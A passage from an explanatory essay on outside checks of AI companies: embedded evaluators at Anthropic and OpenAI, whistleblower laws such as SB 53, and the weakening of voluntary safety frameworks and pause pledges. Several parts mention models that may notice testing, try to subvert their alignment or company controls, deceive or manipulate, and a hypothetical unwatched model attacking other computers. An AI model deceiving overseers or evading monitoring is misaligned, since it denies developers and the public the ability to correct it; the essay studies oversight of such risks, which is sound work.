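The Hugging Face intrusion in July showed the main weakness of testing just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the intrusion, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that models may notice that they are being tested, and that much of the risk depends on how a company monitors its models, which outsiders cannot learn from the model alone.

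In September, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a METR team had begun to receive this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, although it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

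OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements that give defined tasks to METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

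| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four |
| Payment | METR raises its own money | METR raises its own money; all four work under rules on disclosing conflicts of interest |
| Access | Ongoing and similar to an employee's | On site, within an agreed scope; six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Yes, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
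| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced the company to do this, but he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He seems right, because an assessor with a fixed task may do it well and never see a worse problem elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues warn about this mistake, and six weeks leaves little time to discover it.

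One particularly useful term in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether a clean report means that Apollo found nothing or that it could not look. Facebook's users had no such explanation of how much PwC had relied on what management told it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, shows what an evaluator with good access can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models having goals their developers didn't intend was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's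 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

That is very different from saying "low risk", even though METR agreed with the conclusion. If the models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, the conclusion becomes less reassuring with each more capable model.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers were told this but could not examine the examples to judge for themselves how much weaker it was.

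The private and public versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in August as significant but still less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was literally accurate. It resembles a Gujarat reading just below the limit, except that no law set this limit and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

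The review probably had some force over what the public believed, but its force over Anthropic's decisions is harder to see. METR published about three months after the date Anthropic's claim referred to, and Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to keep training or releasing models. Earlier outside tests have sometimes changed a product. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. Those fixes are evidence that the tests had force if the developers would otherwise have missed the problems, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

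### Why developers limit what evaluators see and publish

Developers have two good reasons for limiting access to information. Anthropic argues that some evidence about its models could help malicious people, and that details about computing power and training are commercially sensitive. A public description of a gap in a company's monitoring could help an attacker find it. Theft of a frontier model's weights would be even more serious, because the thief could run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

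Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works inside several rival companies also has to avoid revealing one company's secrets to another.

These concerns are a better reason to control where evaluators work and what they publish than to hide evidence from them. Companies considering a merger already let small teams read each other's secrets in isolated rooms, and evaluators can work on company laptops in company offices, as METR's staff do at Anthropic. It is harder to stop a developer from using the same right of redaction to protect its reputation. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to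 regulators, while the public gets a shorter version. A second reader with no stake in the company could then check whether each redaction had a good reason. This reader would also have to act on what it learns, unlike the FTC, which stayed silent about PwC's 2013 finding.

### Which of the Gujarat conditions AI audits meet

| Gujarat condition | AI arrangements in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the audited party assigns the auditor | Not met |
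| The auditor's pay does not come from the audited party | Met by METR |
| Someone rechecks a random sample of the auditor's work | Not met |
| The auditor earns more for accuracy | Not met |

METR's funding is its greatest advantage over PwC. It has long had a policy of taking no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments from the previous six months. But L can include more than fees. METR needs access to frontier models for its work, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back.

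Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

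The point about revocation is the strongest, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The objection about social ties is also fair, but METR's October review is some evidence that these ties have not made METR timid. Concern for its reputation may also encourage METR to be candid, since its donors presumably want candour and would value its work less after a string of flattering reports. That would make L smaller in the inequality. L would be much larger for a commercial evaluator that hopes to sell other services to the same developer.

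Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields an outside body could assign an auditor for several years at a time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest proposal from evaluators themselves, who want minimum conditions on access, on pay that depends on results, and on when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

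Backchecks would be easier to introduce, at least for part of the work. A government institute or a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made the related point that expert evaluators and repeatable tests are needed as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Broad judgements, such as whether a model would ever turn against its developer, are much harder to check because good evaluators can read the same evidence and reasonably disagree, whereas two chemists who sample the same waste pipe should get similar numbers. Bonuses for accuracy would be hard to apply to these judgements for the same reason, and could reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever checks them.

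Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that had the power to shut plants down before the experiment began. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. A developer could give evaluators a defined role in those decisions without giving them a veto. For example, it could promise not to release a model until its board had read the evaluator's full report and replied to it in writing.

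## Check whether insiders can safely report: whistleblower channels

Employees of an AI company see much of what it doesn't agree to show outside evaluators. But they may keep quiet, like the Boeing staff who knew about the bad simulator result in 2012 and apparently never told the regulator.

A whistleblower channel has to do four things to change that. It has to protect reports about whatever worries the employee, which in AI is often a dangerous but legal practice. It has to protect reports to someone who can act on them. If the company retaliates, it has to provide a remedy before the employee's money runs out. It also has to give employees a reason to take the risk, because whoever gives a warning bears the harm while mostly other people benefit.

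Two American anti-fraud laws provide useful figures on how whistleblower channels perform. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud from retaliation, while the False Claims Act pays them.

### Protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act forbids publicly traded companies from punishing employees for reporting suspected fraud against shareholders. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which campaigns for whistleblowers, called the law "the promised land". An employee who files a complaint about being punished has to show only that the report was a "contributing factor". The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway.

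*Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) covers all of the more than 700 decisions on complaints from the law's first three years. In that time, 491 employees complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates these cases first. Either side could then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The table adds two later counts, one from Moberly and one from the Center for Public Integrity (2010), a non-profit news organisation.

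| Decisions | Cases | Employee won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, complaints from August 2002 to July 2005 | 361 | 13 | 3.6% |
| Judges, to June 2006 | 93 | 6 | 6.5% |
| OSHA, fiscal year 2006 | 159 | 0 | 0% |
| Labor Department, 2002 to June 2010 | 1,091 | 25 | 2.3% |

About two-thirds of the employees who lost at OSHA, and 95 per cent of those who lost before judges, lost on legal grounds, before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. Employees had only 90 days to complain, and a third of those who lost before a judge had missed the deadline. Judges held that the Act did not cover people who worked for a public company's private subsidiaries or contractors. They also rejected claims from employees who had reported fraud in general instead of fraud on shareholders.

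Even when OSHA considered whether a report had led to the punishment, it sided with the employee only 10.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent for judges. Moberly concludes that OSHA misapplied the burden of proof, partly because it lacked money for investigations. The comparison with judges only weakly supports this, since they upheld just six claims in total and their percentage must come from about nine cases.

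Congress and the Supreme Court later fixed some of these faults. In 2010, Congress doubled the deadline to 180 days and made clear that the Act covered many subsidiaries. In 2014, the Court extended protection to contractors' employees.

A low win rate does not prove that the law failed. Nearly all of the 130 employees whose cases OSHA did not decide had settled or withdrawn, and a company that expects to lose has good reason to settle. Michael Delikat, a lawyer for employers, said in Treasury & Risk's *Some employees might feel a little grumpy or dopey* (2007) that many more disputes end before anyone files a complaint, and he thought some complainants were simply disgruntled. If the Act deterred the most blatant retaliation, the remaining complaints would be weaker on average and the win rate would fall. But weak claims cannot explain all of the losses, because a strong claim also fails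 if the employee files it after the 90-day deadline.

### Payment under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the federal government's behalf for cheating the government. The government can take over the case or leave the whistleblower to pursue it. A company that loses owes three times the damage plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered.

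Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblowers' suits, including some filed in earlier years, brought in more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

Fiscal year 2025 was exceptional. The 2024 total was about $3.1 billion, according to the law firm Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025*. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the 2025 total includes large judgments under appeal, such as an uncollected $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen.

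These figures measure different things, so they don't show that paying whistleblowers works better than protecting them. The Sarbanes-Oxley figures count employees who proved that their employer had punished them, while the False Claims Act figures count dollars. A few enormous health care cases could account for most of those dollars even if most suits failed. Neither set shows what would have happened without the law. Some of the fraud would have come to light anyway, and nobody knows how many managers left a whistleblower alone because of Sarbanes-Oxley.

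The design of a channel can greatly change an insider's position. A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint is about the retaliation, so an insider who wins mostly gets back what the company took. Under the False Claims Act, an insider can sue over the fraud itself without waiting for an official to pursue it, and the possible reward gives lawyers a reason to help.

Rewards would be harder to arrange for AI safety, because preventing a disaster recovers no money to share. The False Claims Act could help if a developer lied about security to win a government contract. Otherwise the money would have to come from another source, such as the fine. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, so a share of 15 to 30 per cent would be at most $150,000 to $300,000, much less than employees of AI companies have had at stake.

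### OpenAI's exit agreements

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Another former researcher, William Saunders, told a Senate committee that people who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

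OpenAI withdrew these terms in May 2024, after journalists exposed them. No regulator or court required this. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

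### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 addresses part of that complaint. An older state law lets any employee in California report a suspected violation of law to the government or a manager. Employees can now use it to report suspected violations of SB 53, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk or a company's failure to follow its own safety framework.

The new law goes further for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a legal practice if they have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. According to the text published by FindLaw, the law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, and forbids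 contracts that prevent such reports.

A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Every month, it must tell an employee who files a report what it has done about it. Every quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except that anyone accused in a report does not see that report.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue under the same burden of proof as in Sarbanes-Oxley. The early record of that Act shows that a favourable burden of proof can achieve little if the people applying it read the rest of the law narrowly. But under SB 53 the employee can go straight to court, and a judge can quickly order the company to stop retaliating. When deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

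The late amendments that weakened SB 53's reporting duty also narrowed these protections. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis, lists the removal of contractors among those amendments. The San Francisco Public Press reports that earlier drafts had also covered board members and all employees. Employees who report a danger before it causes harm need reasonable cause for their belief, but they do not have to be right. The newspaper therefore overstates the problem when it says they get protection only if they predict a catastrophe accurately.

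### An engineer reports a legal danger

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California finds that the company leaves an unreleased model running overnight with internet access and nobody watching. She fears the model could break into other organisations' computers. In its safety framework, the company promises only to review the model's logs weekly. It does this, so assume the practice is legal.

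1. **Is she an employee?** SB 53 does not protect contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, thinks a full-time contractor on a long contract might persuade a court to count her as an employee, but she would be risking her job on that argument.

2. **Is she a covered employee?** If her job is to monitor models, very probably. If she maintains the computer network, it is unclear. A broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team.

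3. **Is the danger large enough?** An unsupervised cyberattack is on the law's list. But she must have reasonable cause to believe that the risk is catastrophic in SB 53's sense, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If she expects the model to disable one hospital's systems and kill ten patients, SB 53 does not protect her report.

4. **Whom can she tell?** She can go to her manager, the internal channel, the attorney general or a federal authority. A member of Congress may not count as one. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list at all.

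5. **Will anyone act?** The company's directors will see her report within about three months if she uses the internal channel. If she goes to the attorney general, LawAI finds no clear mandate for that office to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

6. **What if the company fires her?** She can ask for an immediate court order, which stays in force during any appeal, and she can recover her legal fees if she wins. The state can fine the company up to $10,000 for the retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer. Her own claim for damages is a bigger threat.

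Staying anonymous may not help an employee much. If only a few dozen people can use the internal channel, the company may be able to guess who wrote the report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying. The company must accept reports made in good faith, but the law protects employees from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for their belief. An honest employee with a poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim under SB 53 if her employer punished her for it.

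SB 53 protects the engineer fairly well once she qualifies, but she has to judge beforehand whether she does. That judgment would be much easier if the company's framework had promised to monitor the model continuously. Leaving the model unmonitored would then be a violation, which any employee could report regardless of how many people were at risk. A vague framework therefore also weakens the whistleblower channel, because it gives employees fewer violations to report.

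### Broader protection in New York, Europe and Congress

New York's general employment law, which was not written specially for AI, protects workers, including contractors, who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no threshold of 50 casualties, so the same engineer would have a much better claim there, even if she feared for only one hospital.

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports about providers of general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, and also relatives who might suffer retaliation, whom SB 53 leaves out, as LawAI notes. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public.

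The report must concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a practice that is legal in California may still be a breach in Europe. The greater difficulty is that the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but should not expect European law to protect her job.

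The main proposal in the US Congress is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the Senate in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger from AI, whether or not it involves breaking the law. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*. The tracker still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version had become law by late August, when Sayidali and colleagues described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

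A different bill, from October, would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill would presumably cover most AI companies.

### What happened to insiders in 2026

The public cannot yet tell how often employees have used SB 53's channels. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports their office receives.

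The best-known dispute of the year was about contact with outside evaluators. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reported on 1 October that OpenAI accused three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, of violating its rules on handling sensitive information. All three deny the accusation. The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) says Korbak had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

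A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", according to *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a blog that draws on TechCrunch and CNBC. OpenAI replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

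Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their jobs allowed. Koch and the other two writers are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers. Even if the researchers' account is correct, SB 53 might not protect them, because it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Other employees may also become more cautious, whether or not OpenAI was right, because they can see the dismissals but not the evidence.

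In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and that she denies discriminating. SB 53's burden of proof is meant for disputes like this, in which the company controls most of the evidence about its motives. But it would help her only if her warning was on a protected subject, and a risk to children from an ordinary product would probably not count as catastrophic under the law.

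Many AI company employees speak publicly about the industry in general. *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and elsewhere signed a letter asking the US government for regulation. Signing a letter with a thousand other people is much safer than accusing your own employer, and people who felt afraid would not have signed. An anonymous survey of staff at each company would be better evidence of whether insiders can safely report. It could cover whether they know where to report a danger, whether they would do so, and what happened to the last person they know who tried.

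### The case against broad protection

AI companies worry that broad whistleblower protection would encourage leaks. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. He said the aim was to protect the public while taking developers' concern for their trade secrets seriously.

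Three business groups raised a different objection in a letter quoted by the California Legislature. They argued that "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective standard that suits research badly, because researchers often disagree about what is risky. A company might then struggle to dismiss an underperforming employee who had once raised a far-fetched concern. The groups preferred existing laws, which set a clearer standard because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct.

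Concern about leaks is a good reason not to protect everything an employee might post online, but a weak reason not to protect more people who report to the government. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, and it exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. Contractors who test models for dangerous abilities can keep secrets as well as employees can. Without a safe official channel, a worried insider may be more likely to go to a journalist, as happened with OpenAI's exit agreements.

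Sayidali and colleagues answer the objection that the standard is vague by pointing out that federal law has used almost the same one for government employees for decades. The business groups also exaggerated what existing law does. They said Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report dangers to public health, but the Act is about fraud, and in its early years judges rejected even reports of fraud if it was not the kind the Act covered.

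A company has to spend time and legal fees on a weak complaint even if it wins. But the Sarbanes-Oxley record suggests that officials are willing to reject claims, including some that deserved a hearing. A threshold of 50 casualties is also a poor way to filter out weak claims, since it excludes a well-documented danger to ten people and admits a speculative one to millions.

Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to reports made to embedded evaluators without making leaks much more likely. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, already work under rules about what they may publish, and they understand the technology better than most officials do. An engineer could then report a legal but dangerous practice to someone in the same office who can judge it, without first having to estimate how many people it might kill.

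## Check who can change the rules: AI companies' safety frameworks

AI developers write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. A framework can therefore be insignificant, if the developer promises only what it already planned to do, or unstable, if the developer promises more but amends the framework before the promise constrains it. In either case, someone who checked only for violations would find none.

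### Voluntary supervision on Wall Street

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once supervised large investment banks under a programme that they could leave at any time. From 2004, a bank could ask the SEC to exempt its brokerage from the usual rule on capital, the cushion that absorbs a firm's losses, so that the brokerage could calculate its capital with mathematical models. In return, the bank's parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group, including previously unregulated businesses. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

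The parent company had to hold capital equal to at least 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, keep enough cash and similar resources to last a year without unsecured loans, and open its books to SEC staff. The banks agreed partly because the new way of calculating capital was more favourable to them, and partly because the European Union would have restricted their business there if they had no supervisor for the whole group.

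Bear Stearns met its capital and liquidity requirements even in the week it collapsed in March 2008, by its own figures, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC’s Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008). The liquidity rule assumed that lenders would keep lending against good collateral, but that March many of them stopped. SEC staff had known that the bank was exceeding its internal limits on mortgage investments and had borrowed heavily, but they did not make it change course. The inspector general's expert found no sign that they had pressed it to raise more capital before March 2008. They acted as if they had no mandate to do so while its capital ratio stayed above 10 per cent.

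By late September, Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to supervision by the Federal Reserve. The SEC was ending the programme. SEC chairman Christopher Cox concluded in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme's perceived mandate, and he attributed the inspector general's main findings to the SEC's lack of legal authority over the parent companies.

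Cox had an interest in blaming the programme's design, since the alternative was to blame his own staff. The inspector general mainly criticised what the staff failed to demand, rather than any threats by banks to leave. But the banks' freedom to leave could have made the staff timid even if nobody mentioned it. The inspector general did not try to establish why Bear Stearns failed, and stricter supervision might not have saved it. Still, the bank's compliance with the 10 per cent rule was poor evidence that 10 per cent was enough.

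AI developers have even been free to choose their own thresholds, whereas the SEC set the 10 per cent figure for these banks.

### The retreat from promises to pause

Several early frameworks included a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if the company could not make it safe enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 4 June. Anthropic got a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−.

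Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of the experts share its concerns, so a different panel might have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the panel's opinions, because outsiders can compare the dated versions of each framework.

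Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

By May 2025, this promise had an exception, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quote in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic reasoned that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, its own models would add little to the overall risk, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

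Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the company's promise to pause unilaterally. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described what remained as a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The new policy also added regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, with outside review of some of the reports. Anthropic then revised the policy repeatedly, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

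**OpenAI** has used the second version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical, and the responses to a Critical capability include halting development. But OpenAI can adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' models. To do so, it must conclude that the overall risk of severe harm will not increase, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other companies'.

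**Google DeepMind** made its Frontier Safety Framework less specific between versions 2.0 and 3.0. One threshold in version 2.0 referred to AI that substantially accelerates AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding on a release.

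**Meta**'s framework of July 2025 had a threshold that applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might fall below it because a competitor's model offered the same help. Meta's more detailed framework of April 2026 gave more attention to loss of control, but the institute's reviewers concluded that Meta had also backtracked on pausing.

The table summarises who makes decisions under these frameworks and who approves changes to them. It draws on Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute.

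| Company | Who decides whether to go ahead | What the framework discloses about approving changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if a comparison with competitors plays a major role | The board approves changes and consults the Trust (2025 version) |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, which can act without its Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse a decision | Not covered in either assessment |
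| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function"; version 2.0 had named three councils | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |
| Meta | A leadership team; the framework gives the board no power over releases | Not covered in either assessment |

Anthropic's requirement for the Trust's approval is a real check because it applies when the company most wants to exempt itself. But it covers a decision made under the policy, and the 2025 version required only consultation with the Trust for changes to the policy itself.

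### Why the companies changed their minds

Explaining Anthropic's decision, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Anthropic's new policy, if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast" with a fixed trigger.

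Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. Readers of his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about how much the company had promised. One cited an earlier essay on such commitments, which included a promise to delay AI development "if needed" and did not explicitly exempt a company whose rivals kept developing AI, though it also discussed escape clauses.

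Anthropic's argument is reasonable if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, because a pause would delay the harm very little. It is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, since nobody else could yet cause the same harm. A promise that depends on competitors is therefore defensible in principle, but the company usually judges for itself how close its competitors are.

Such promises also make each company's standard depend on the other companies' standards. If the least careful developer lowers its safeguards, the others can cite this to lower theirs without breaking their frameworks. OpenAI's conditions should slow the decline because they require its safeguards to remain better than its competitors', but its safeguards could still fall a long way if its competitors' fell first.

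By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. The companies had not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. A coordinated stop would address their objection about competitors, but none of them has to stop until someone arranges one.

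### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues' study from December 2025 is the most detailed assessment of AI companies' safety frameworks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 per cent on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

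| Area | Median | Best company | Best of every framework combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI scored 33 per cent overall, Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, as the last column shows. Much of the weakness therefore comes from companies declining to promise what a competitor already promises. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow long-established practices, such as internal audit, from other industries.

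All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their frameworks use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them, so nobody trying to enforce a framework could prove that a company had exceeded its limits.

These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the evaluation results it had promised to share. A company may also have good practices that it keeps private. The criteria test whether a commitment exists, so a company can score well for defining a threshold that is too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

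### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reduces the risks, but doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but doesn't need anyone's approval.

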